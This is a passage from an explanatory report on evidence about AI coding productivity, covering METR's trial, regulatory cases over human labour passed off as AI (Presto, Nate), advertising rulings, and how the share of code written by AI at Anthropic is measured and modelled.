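The trial had only 16 developers, and the bottom of its interval is close to zero. The 246 tasks are also not independent, since one unusual developer could influence many of them. When Becker and colleagues allowed for this by resampling developers before tasks, the interval became somewhat wider. However, the estimates for 75% of the developers showed a slowdown, so the result did not depend on a few people. The recordings also gave a similar figure to the developers' reports, so careless timekeeping does not explain the slowdown.

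Another objection is that the developers had too little practice. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor. AI slowed those users about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one apparent exception in the original analysis was a developer with more than 50 hours in Cursor, who seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks brings the estimated speedup for highly experienced users to roughly zero. With only two such developers, the trial cannot show whether much more practice would have helped.

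Developers who relied on AI the most may also have chosen not to take part, because participants had to do about half their tasks without it. Becker and colleagues could not rule this out, although nobody raised it during recruitment.

The point about familiar code, which Becker and colleagues make themselves, limits how far the result applies but does not undermine the measurement. The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers already knew well, and one developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on a tool they had never used. The trial is therefore compatible with large gains in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

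Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse in mature projects, though they note that no study was designed to test this. The age of the code may matter less than how well the programmer knows it. In *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), students working on an existing codebase took 35% less time with Copilot and passed an average of 6.3 automated tests instead of 4.2.

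Someone outside METR later reanalyzed the trial to see how well a single trial can predict the results of others with different developers, projects and tools. One trial can't show how much results vary between trials, so the analyst estimated that variation from collections of medical and economic experiments. If results vary as much as they did in the economic experiments, AI's average effect could plausibly range from 55% less time to 193% more. With narrower assumptions based on the medical trials, the range was about 29% less to 70% more. The probability that AI slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions.

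METR's data are thus compatible with both large speedups and large slowdowns elsewhere, even with the AI of early 2025. These ranges are wide mostly because of the borrowed assumptions, and the economic assumptions drew on only six meta-analyses. The reanalysis barely changed the estimate for METR's own 16 developers.

Readers who applied the headline to AI coding tools in general went beyond the evidence, as did those who applied the 55% figure to all programming. Becker and colleagues listed several such misreadings in their paper, including the claim that AI did not speed up most developers. They also said better AI might soon speed up developers in the same setting, and by February 2026 METR thought this had probably happened.

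### How fast it felt

METR (2025) considered presenting its result mainly as evidence that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up, because that finding was statistically stronger than the slowdown and more likely to hold in other settings. The trial's confidence interval for time saved is entirely below zero, far from the 20% that developers believed they had saved. METR kept the slowdown in its headline because it was confident in the measurement and did not want to choose what readers saw based on its own expectations about AI.

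Part of the explanation may be that AI made the work easier without making it quicker. Some developers said tasks took less effort with AI, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something from it other than speed.

Self-reports can also understate AI's benefit. In the Copilot exercise, participants estimated a 35% productivity gain, well below the measured one. Those who had used Copilot gave the same average estimate as those who had only watched a one-minute video about it, so the estimates seem to have reflected a general impression of the tool more than experience of the task.

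If those participants meant output per hour, 35% more output is equivalent to about 26% less time. METR's developers expected a 24% time saving before their trial and estimated 20% after it. The average beliefs in the two experiments were nearly the same, but the measured effect was 19% more time in METR's trial and 56% less in the other. A survey of either group would have shown a moderate speedup, far from the measured effect in both cases.

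Individual impressions can be further off. One student in the 2025 experiment felt "4 to 5 times more productive" with Copilot than with Google searches, while the students' average times imply a speedup of about 1.5 times. The student may have been an exception or had other tasks in mind, but a quotation like this is more effective in advertising than the average.

The developers in METR's study were better at judging which tasks suited AI than at estimating how much time it would save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, but the less time they expected to save, the more it slowed them down. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. A programmer's opinion about where AI helps most may therefore be more reliable than their estimate of the hours saved.

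## 2024 to 2026: who checks claims of automation, and how often

A controlled experiment can show how much a tool speeds up programmers, but not whether people are secretly doing the work of a particular company's AI product. Between 2024 and 2026, US regulators and prosecutors, an advertising watchdog, an Australian union and several journalists looked into claims by individual companies. Some could read private staff messages, while others saw only what the company chose to give them.

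### Securities regulators and prosecutors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts against companies that mislead investors. It can compel evidence, so it can compare what a company told investors with what its staff told each other.

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold Presto Voice, a product that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), software in the company's own version turned the customer's speech into text. A worker in a country such as the Philippines or India then read the text and entered the order, and software read a confirmation aloud.

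| System behind Presto Voice | In use | Orders that needed an off-site worker |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed from another company, Hi Auto | From 2021 | Some (the SEC gives no rate) |
| Presto's original version | From September 2022 | 100% |
| Presto's advanced version, at a few pilot sites | From June 2023 | About 70% |

Presto also told investors that its "non-intervention" rate was above 95%. This counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order that a worker in the Philippines had typed in still counted as having none. The rate gave restaurant owners some idea of how often their employees would have to step in, although Presto later put the average for its own technology at 85%. Investors could not use it to judge whether Presto would need to hire more people as it grew.

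In October 2022 a Presto executive warned colleagues not to mention an "automation rate" to customers, because it suggested that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another executive objected that Presto was quoting its 95% figure to investors while "AI is doing NONE of the work". That August, according to Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus*, Presto was still claiming to take more than 95% of orders "without any human intervention".

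Presto corrected the record in stages between October and December 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation. It first disclosed that off-site workers existed, then that over 70% of orders needed them, and finally that this figure applied only to the pilot sites and that the rate at most other locations was 100%. In January 2025 the SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again. It imposed no fine after considering the company's cooperation and poor finances. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings.

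The 70% figure is not a failure rate. Presto's later chief executive, quoted in Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, argued that workers stepped in too often, which made the AI look less capable than it was. He had an interest in saying this, but it is plausible, because when a worker takes over early, nobody learns whether the software would have got the order right. His explanation does not apply to the original version, which could not process any order by itself.

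In April 2025, the SEC also sued Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. Nate supposedly let customers buy from any online shop with one tap, with AI filling in the sizes, addresses and payment details. Saniger raised more than $42 million from investors.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), a prospective investor's employee asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a person had to get involved. He replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% for the company's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, as Nate finished raising about $34 million more, an employee confirmed to Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

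*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, also puts the automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases. They also allege that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the true rate and told people the data was a trade secret.

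Before one fund invested, an employee of the fund bought something through the app, and the purchase went through. According to the SEC, Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete test purchases, and he gave them potential investors' email addresses so that staff could quickly process any later orders from those investors. Trying the app therefore showed that purchases went through, but gave a false impression of who was doing the work.

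The "zero" figure applies to a particular period. From autumn 2021, Nate completed a significant portion of purchases with bots, which are simpler programs that can handle only the websites they have been trained on. The SEC does not count these bots as the AI that Saniger had promised, but it does not claim that Nate never automated anything.

These are still allegations. *The First Real Test* (2026), a June briefing from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that Saniger had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $250,000 bond. The criminal court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and a conference for 5 November 2026. The firm calls this the first case about AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

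The SEC and prosecutors obtained the most detailed evidence but acted slowly. In June 2022, almost three years before the charges, the technology site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI. Nate then failed to raise more money and closed in January 2023.

### Advertising and consumer bodies

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is part of the US advertising industry's self-regulation system. It cannot compel anyone to produce documents, so it depends largely on the evidence that advertisers submit. It asks whether a company had a "reasonable basis" for its claim. A ruling against an advertiser often means that the evidence did not support the claim, not that the claim was false.

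In May 2025 NAD decided a case about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and other office programs (not GitHub Copilot, the coding tool). Microsoft had advertised that 67% of users "say they are more productive" at 6 weeks, 70% at 10 weeks and 75% after that. The figures came from a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work and rated their agreement with statements on a five-point scale.

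The National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) concerns a survey in which users said Copilot made them more productive. The survey measured how productive users felt, but NAD objected that the exact percentages and time periods in the claim made it look like a finding about how productive they were. Users also knew that Copilot was meant to make them productive, which may have biased their answers. NAD did not dispute that users gave these answers, but it thought the word "say" was not enough to correct the impression.

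Microsoft argued that people must perceive a benefit from a tool to use it and gain from it. This is a good reason to ask users how they feel, but the developers in METR's trial perceived a benefit even though AI had slowed them down.

The Microsoft survey has two further weaknesses. First, the three percentages come from people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and those who got little out of it may have stopped using it before the tenth week. The share of users who feel more productive would then rise even if nobody became more productive. Second, that share doesn't measure how much time users saved, and could be 75% whether they saved five minutes a week or a whole day.

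NAD judges the overall impression an advertisement makes, and it holds that even a literally true statement, as Microsoft's arguably was, can mislead. It recommended that Microsoft either drop the claim or disclose its basis. Microsoft disagreed with some of NAD's conclusions but agreed to follow the recommendations.

Microsoft had also made bolder claims, including that Copilot users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote first drafts 43% faster. It withdrew these claims during the inquiry, so NAD never judged them, and its decision does not prove them false.

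NAD found reasonable support for Microsoft's claims that Copilot could summarise documents and draft new content, but wanted clearer disclosure about Business Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft also called Copilot. Microsoft's advertising used the word "seamlessly", but the chatbot produced only text, which users had to copy into Word or PowerPoint.

NAD also looked into Google's "Hands-on with Gemini" video, which Google had made from still images and typed prompts. Kelley Drye's *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* reports that Google agreed to remove the video from search results and show it only alongside the blog post that explained how it was made. NAD was satisfied and closed the case without ruling on whether the original video was misleading. The case ended in September 2024, nine months after the video came out, and most of its viewers had probably already seen it by then.

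The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has the legal power to investigate and issue binding orders. NAD's Copilot decision cites the FTC's January 2025 order against DoNotPay, a subscription service that had advertised itself as a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The dispute was about whether the product worked as described, a test that a service could fail even if AI did all the work, or pass with hidden human staff.

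### A union and an employment tribunal

Employees can often see whether a new system has reduced the work, because they do whatever is left. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot" to handle phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

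The Finance Sector Union's members disagreed. In *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the union says calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. It also says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank repeatedly refused to be open about its call volumes.

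In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank said its original assessment was an error because it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The bank also confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to say it no longer needed the 45 jobs (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*).

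The bank did not concede that the bot had failed. The bot may have taken 2,000 calls a week while the total still rose for other reasons. But even the bank's own figure makes the cuts hard to explain. Two thousand calls a week is about 44 for each of 45 people, or roughly one every 50 minutes in a full-time job. Unless the calls were unusually long, they would not have kept 45 people busy. Anyone with both numbers could have checked this when the bank announced the cuts.

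### The press

Journalists have no power to demand documents, so they rely on leaks, former staff and their own tests. These methods can expose a false claim quickly, but they can also lead journalists to report that a true claim is false.

RentAHuman, a website that attracted wide coverage in early 2026, offered a marketplace where AI agents could hire people for physical tasks. Eva Wolfangel investigated it for the German newspaper Die Zeit. Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools, summarized her main findings in English in *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Christopher Helm, a researcher in business computing, had discovered that anyone could read the site's internal data without a password. He downloaded about 500,000 profiles in February and found that more than 400,000 were duplicates. Every profile showed zero completed bookings.

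A zero in a database could mean that the site had failed to record bookings, so Helm also contacted hundreds of users. None had received a job, although some had paid $10 a month for a badge meant to make agents notice them. Wolfangel spoke to three people who had publicly said that a bot called Memeothy had hired them. All three had approached the bot themselves and had dealt with it on the social network X, not on RentAHuman.

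The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a similar experience. A WIRED reporter spent two days looking for work on the site and was paid nothing. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers to Anthropic for a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated.

Artificial Studio goes too far in saying that the agents were "nowhere to be found". Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks on the site and found that 99 were posted through channels meant for software. People can also use these channels by writing a simple script, so this does not prove that the 99 tasks came from agents. The result is consistent with Helm's finding, because posting a task does not mean that anyone completed it. The evidence suggests that software posted some of the tasks but that few or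 no people had been hired through the site by February.

Artificial Studio also says that the founders' real aim was to sell the web address at a profit. It relies on a post in which one founder, Alexander Liteplo, wrote that this might become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". That could have been a joke or a boast. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists the company as active (*RentAHuman*), which counts somewhat against the theory. In the same listing, Liteplo claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. If most of the profiles were duplicates, the number of users was far lower. The revenue could be real even if no agent hired anyone, because 2,000 people paying $10 a month for badges would produce it.

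News reports about Builder.ai made the opposite mistake. The London start-up, backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps and promoted an AI system called Natasha. When it went bankrupt in 2025, outlets including Mashable, MSN and India's Business Standard reported that its AI had really been human engineers, 700 of them in some versions. The Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a cryptocurrency enthusiast with no record of reporting. A finance writer repeated it to more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications quoted him.

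The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer had also repeated the claim. After interviews with former Builder.ai engineers, it published a correction, *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*. Those interviewed said about 15 engineers, mostly in Britain, had built Natasha's code generator. The generator used OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models to plan the steps and write the code. It wrote tests first and submitted its code for review only if the tests passed.

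The engineers could also explain where the number probably came from. Builder.ai employed 500 to 1,000 developers through outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania and elsewhere to build apps for customers. The company was open about using people, and in 2021 it advertised that Natasha and a "network of geeks" would build the customer's idea.

The newsletter also argues that hidden workers would have been too slow to pass for a machine, since a person needs 10 to 30 minutes to write even a modest piece of code. By 2024 the easiest way for them to answer fast enough would have been to use an AI model themselves, which would have made hiring them pointless. This argument shows that the alleged fraud would have been foolish, but it does not rule the fraud out. The engineers' account is better evidence because it includes details that others could check, such as the models, the size of the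 team and a log of the generator running in April 2024.

These engineers were worried about their careers, so they had a reason to defend their work. It is also unclear from their account how much of each customer's app AI wrote. Builder.ai was working on more than 500 apps with hundreds of outsourced developers, so people probably did a large part of the work. The developers did not pretend to be the AI, but a customer who thought that Natasha built the apps alone would also have been mistaken.

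Builder.ai's best-documented problem was its accounts. According to the Financial Times, the company had cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million, and its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Bloomberg's *US Prosecutors Sought Builder.ai Data After Sales Overstated* (2025) reports that prosecutors asked for accounting policies and a list of customers. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reports that investigators later sought a former finance chief's messages to the company's auditor.

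### How often anyone checks

The SEC brought at least six cases involving companies that promoted AI between March 2024 and April 2025. Quinn Emanuel names five of them but leaves out Presto, so its list is not a complete count. In two of the six, Presto and Nate, the SEC said that people were doing work credited to AI. The other four were different:

- Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, claimed AI abilities they did not have and paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000.
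- The former head of the advertising company Kubient allegedly made up results for a fraud-detection product. He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a prison sentence of a year and a day.
- The founder of Joonko, a hiring start-up, faced fraud charges.

Any such count depends on what qualifies as an AI case. In April 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn announced charges against executives of a company that sold AI-based business automation. But Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) explains that the alleged lies were about the company's finances. A count that includes this case or the Builder.ai investigation therefore includes alleged accounting fraud at AI companies.

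NAD's case numbers give a rough idea of its capacity. A decision from January 2022 is number 7033, and the Copilot decision from May 2025 is number 7390. If NAD numbers its cases in order, it handles a little over 100 a year across all products, and AI claims can be only a fraction of these.

In the Copilot decision, NAD listed 12 of Microsoft's express claims. It found support for four, wanted clearer disclosure for two and judged one unsupported as worded. Microsoft withdrew the other five before NAD could assess them. NAD chose these claims for review, so the proportions do not apply to Microsoft's advertising in general or to the industry's.

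None of these counts shows how often companies' claims are false. The expected number of exposed false claims is N × f × d, where N is the number of claims made, f is the fraction that are false and d is the chance that someone exposes a false one. Suppose companies had made 1,000 claims and regulators had exposed six as false. We would expect six if 60% of the claims were false and 1% of those were exposed, but also if 1% were false and 60% of those were exposed.

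Dividing by the number of claims checked does not solve the problem, because regulators and journalists tend to investigate after a complaint, a leak or a company's collapse. In another invented example, 100 of 1,000 claims are false. Investigators check half of the false claims, because these attract suspicion, and 5% of the 900 true ones. Of the 95 claims they check, 50 are false, a rate of 53%, although the true rate is 10%. Checks that confirm a claim also attract less attention, and exposures like the Builder.ai story can be wrong.

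Enforcement counts also lag behind the technology. The SEC's order against Presto came more than three years after the first misleading statements, and the charges against Saniger came about six years after he began seeking investors. A rise in cases in 2026 could therefore reflect exaggerated claims made in 2022, when the products were much weaker.

To estimate the rate of false claims directly, someone would have to draw claims at random from a defined list, such as every statement about automation in one year's company filings, and check each one the same way. Even a sample of 100 would be informative. If 20 were false, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 29%. The same sample would show how many of the claims anyone had checked before. The difficult part would be getting inside access, since the investor who tested Nate's app saw a successful purchase but could not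 tell that a person had made it.

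## March 2025 to July 2026: how much code AI writes at AI companies

AI companies' most common claim about their own work is that AI writes most of their code. Outsiders can't inspect that code, but they can easily follow one such claim, about Anthropic, over time. Anthropic's leaders and staff repeated it for more than a year, and the company then published a figure with a definition.

### How companies count

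Google has published the formula it used for its autocomplete tools. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, define AI's share as

accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

and leave pasted text out of the count. By this measure AI wrote 50% of the code in June 2024. In 2022 the share had been only 2.6%, according to Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*.

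Small changes to the formula can change the percentage a lot. Suppose a programmer accepts 300 characters from AI, types 300 and pastes 400. Google's formula gives 50%, but including the pasted text would give 30%. If the programmer later deletes half of the AI's text, Google's formula still gives 50%, because it counts all accepted text, even if it is later deleted. Windsurf's *Percentage of Code Written* describes a measure for users of the company's code editor that counts only code that persists. That measure would give 150/450, or 33%. Windsurf adds that the figure is not meant as an absolute measure of productivity.

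Google's own figures do not form a single series. In October 2024, Sundar Pichai said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, well below Google's figure of 50% from four months earlier. Google's tools are unlikely to have got worse in that time, so the two figures probably counted different things. By April 2026, Pichai's figure was 75%.

A formula designed for autocomplete is also a poor measure of how much work agents do. When a programmer describes a task in English and an agent writes the files, the programmer types almost no code. The AI's share of the code then approaches 100%, however closely the programmer directed the work.

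Another method is to look for the labels that agents leave behind. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories for signs of AI agents. In data up to autumn 2025, they found 850,157 commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most such studies search only for the agent's own account, which would have found 28,154 of these commits, or 3.3%. Nearly all the others were identifiable by a note in the commit message.

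Even the larger number is a minimum, since some tools leave no label. In data from late 2024, 28,909 projects contained a settings file for the code editor Cursor, but none of their commits mentioned Cursor. Labels can also overstate AI's share of the lines, because a commit that names Claude as co-author may contain code that a person typed.

### Detecting AI code by its style

Researchers can also estimate AI's share without any labels. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, did this for functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job, in the programming language Python:

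1. They collected about 4,000 functions written by people. Many dated from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed.
2. One AI model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. This produced pairs that did the same job, one by a person and one by AI.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to tell the two kinds apart.
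4. They ran it on 31 million functions from public projects, dating from 2019 to 2024.

Given one function of each kind, the classifier scores the AI's function higher about 96% of the time. It still makes mistakes, so the researchers corrected the total with the formula

y = (d − f) / (t − f)

where y is AI's true share, d is the share that the classifier flags, t is the share of AI functions that it correctly flags, and f is the share of human functions that it wrongly flags. With invented numbers, if it flags 34% of all functions, catches 90% of the AI ones and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones, AI's share is (34 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 30%.

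The estimate for the end of 2024 was 30.1% for programmers in the United States, 24.3% for Germany and 11.7% for China. The version published in *Science* in 2026 lowered the American figure to 29%, according to the Complexity Science Hub, the Austrian institute that led the study.

The estimate was close to zero in 2020 and jumped after the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT, which is good evidence that the classifier does detect AI-written code. Its error rates are less certain, because the researchers measured them on functions written entirely by humans or entirely by one of three OpenAI models. Real functions often mix human and AI code, and newer models may write in a different style.

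The study also shows that AI's share of the code can be much larger than its effect on output. The *Science* version estimates that AI raised programmers' output, measured by their code contributions, by 3.6%, although it wrote 29% of the functions. The first version estimated a 2.4% increase. These estimates come from comparing the same programmers at different times, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial.

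### The 90% prediction

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it.

By September, when the six months ended, Amodei was saying Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied "on many teams" and said it was not uniform. News articles mostly repeated the "absolutely true" statement without this qualification.

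Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, checked the claim that month. He first had to decide what the prediction meant, and he generously assumed that Amodei was talking only about Anthropic. He counted merged code of the kind that employees write or might have written, including low-value code they would not have bothered to write by hand, but not code that models produce during their own training.

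Greenblatt concluded that AI wrote about 50% of Anthropic's merged lines of code on average, and about 90% on a minority of teams. He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if all useful code counted, including scripts that run only once. He had no access to Anthropic's data, so these are informed estimates based on public statements and private conversations with employees.

Amodei's prediction had failed by Greenblatt's definition. Greenblatt expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. If Amodei meant all professional programming, as many listeners assumed, his prediction was even further off. Microsoft's chief executive had put AI's share of the company's code at about 30% in April 2025.

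Greenblatt was less troubled by the missed date than by Amodei's failure to correct the record. He asked Anthropic to publish a figure in a formal document, with an explanation of what it covered.

### From "pretty much 100%" to "more than 80%"

The informal figures kept rising. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X around January 2026 that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months. He had submitted 22 sets of changes one day and 27 the day before. In a ten-hour day, 27 sets is about one every 22 minutes, which leaves a person little time to study each one. Cherny also said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company.

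Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. Cherny's statement about his own work is plausible, since he would know whether he had typed any code, but he would know less about what everyone else had done.

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the 90% prediction had come true at Anthropic. But he called it "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly taken it to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. He said AI could write every line of code and still not do all of an engineer's tasks, such as setting up computers, testing features and writing memos. He guessed coding models were making work about 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

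Anthropic published its documented figure in June 2026, reporting that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025.

| When | Source | AI's share at Anthropic | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Amodei | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Amodei | 90% | First the company, then "many teams" |
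| October 2025 | Greenblatt | About 50% | Merged lines, company average |
| January 2026 | Cherny | "Pretty much 100%" | Code across the company |
| January 2026 | Spokesperson | 70% to 90% | Code across the company |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Merged lines traced to Claude |

The documented figure is lower than some that Anthropic's leaders gave many months earlier, although the models had improved a great deal in between. According to a footnote, the leaders' figures of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, which the documented figure excludes.

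This explanation makes the October claim easier to defend, because Greenblatt also thought a broad count might come close to 90%. But Amodei did not mention the broad definition in his exchange with Benioff, and his own correction was about teams, not scripts.

Claude may well have written close to 90% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic traced 82% of merged lines to Claude, that Claude wrote another 3% that nobody traced, that other software generated 5%, and that people wrote 10%. Without the 5% from other software, Claude's share would be 85/95, or 89%. If the real share was about that high, the prediction came true about 14 months after Amodei made it, later than he predicted but within Greenblatt's range.

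OpenAI has made a similar but looser claim. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's models were "authoring or co-authoring" a similar percentage of its code. Co-authored code can include code written mostly by people.

Some reports of the June figure also changed its meaning. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, suggests that Claude was writing itself, although the article correctly says the figure refers to merged code. Anthropic's codebase presumably also includes ordinary software, such as its website and internal tools.

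### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the publication, it gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025. The difference matters somewhat because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to rise in 2025.

Anthropic attributes the increase to the "typical engineer", but the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous year. Individual engineers' increases can be far from that average. If two engineers in a group of ten merged 35 times as much code as before and the other eight merged 1.25 times as much, the group's average would be eight times as much.

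Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Many of its staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code implied. He defined the gain as how many times faster researchers without AI would have to do all their work to be as useful as researchers with AI. This is close to value uplift, the term used below. He assumed that AI helped only with coding.

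His simplest model uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, such as thinking and writing, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code increases by a factor M and other work stays the same, research output increases by

U = M^β

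With M = 8 and β = 0.5, value uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The gain in Kwa's model can exceed the factor of 2 that Amdahl's law would allow, because that limit assumes people keep coding and other work in the same proportions. In the model, they produce much more code for each unit of other work, and the extra code is worth something, though each further line adds less.

The result depends heavily on β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked thought reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. Value uplift would be 1.9 at a β of 0.3 and 4.3 at 0.7, and it would pass 2 at one third.

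### Why substitution barely matters

More code may not help much if researchers are short of something else, such as good ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily code and other work can replace each other. When σ is near 0, more of one is useless without more of the other, and when σ is high, either can replace the other. The Cobb-Douglas model assumes that σ is 1.

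Kwa therefore tried a more general model in which σ can vary. Let g be how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way, then

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but M is 8, so each value of σ implies a particular g and U. When σ is 2 and β is 0.5, for example, the equations reduce to g² = 4g + 4, which gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are similar:

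| σ | Speedup of coding (g) | Time now spent coding | Value uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Value uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. That speedup would also have freed many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speedup would explain the eightfold increase.

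The two effects offset each other so well partly by luck. For values of σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)²/2] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M = e², or about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that, so σ matters little here. It would matter a great deal if code output had risen a hundredfold.

The eightfold figure also rules out very low values of σ. At σ = 0, with half of researchers' time originally spent on coding, code output could at most double. A value of 0.3 would mean Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time on coding, which Kwa finds implausible. Anthropic could narrow the range further by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

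Kwa also considered that AI probably speeds up writing routine code more than writing important code. In one version, half of the original coding time went to each kind, and AI made writing routine code 22.6 times faster and writing important code 2.8 times faster. Value uplift was then 2.49. It ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 across the splits he considered plausible.

### How the gain could be smaller

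All these models treat a line of code from 2026 as equivalent to one from 2024. Kwa gives three plausible reasons the real value uplift could be below 2.

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added about 1.83 times as many lines per task when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 2.57. As a rough correction, dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a real increase of about 4.4. The square root of 4.4 is 2.1, and the version with routine and important code gives 1.84 to 2.08.

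The same trial is a reason to be wary of any line count. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. If 1.83 is about right for the whole group as the ratio of lines per task with AI to lines per task without it, developers using AI produced roughly 54% more lines per hour (1.83/1.19) while finishing fewer tasks in the same time.

Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase in code per person at Anthropic. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. Wordiness could explain that rise only if the newer models wrote much wordier code than the ones just before them, and he did not have the impression that they did. But he concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

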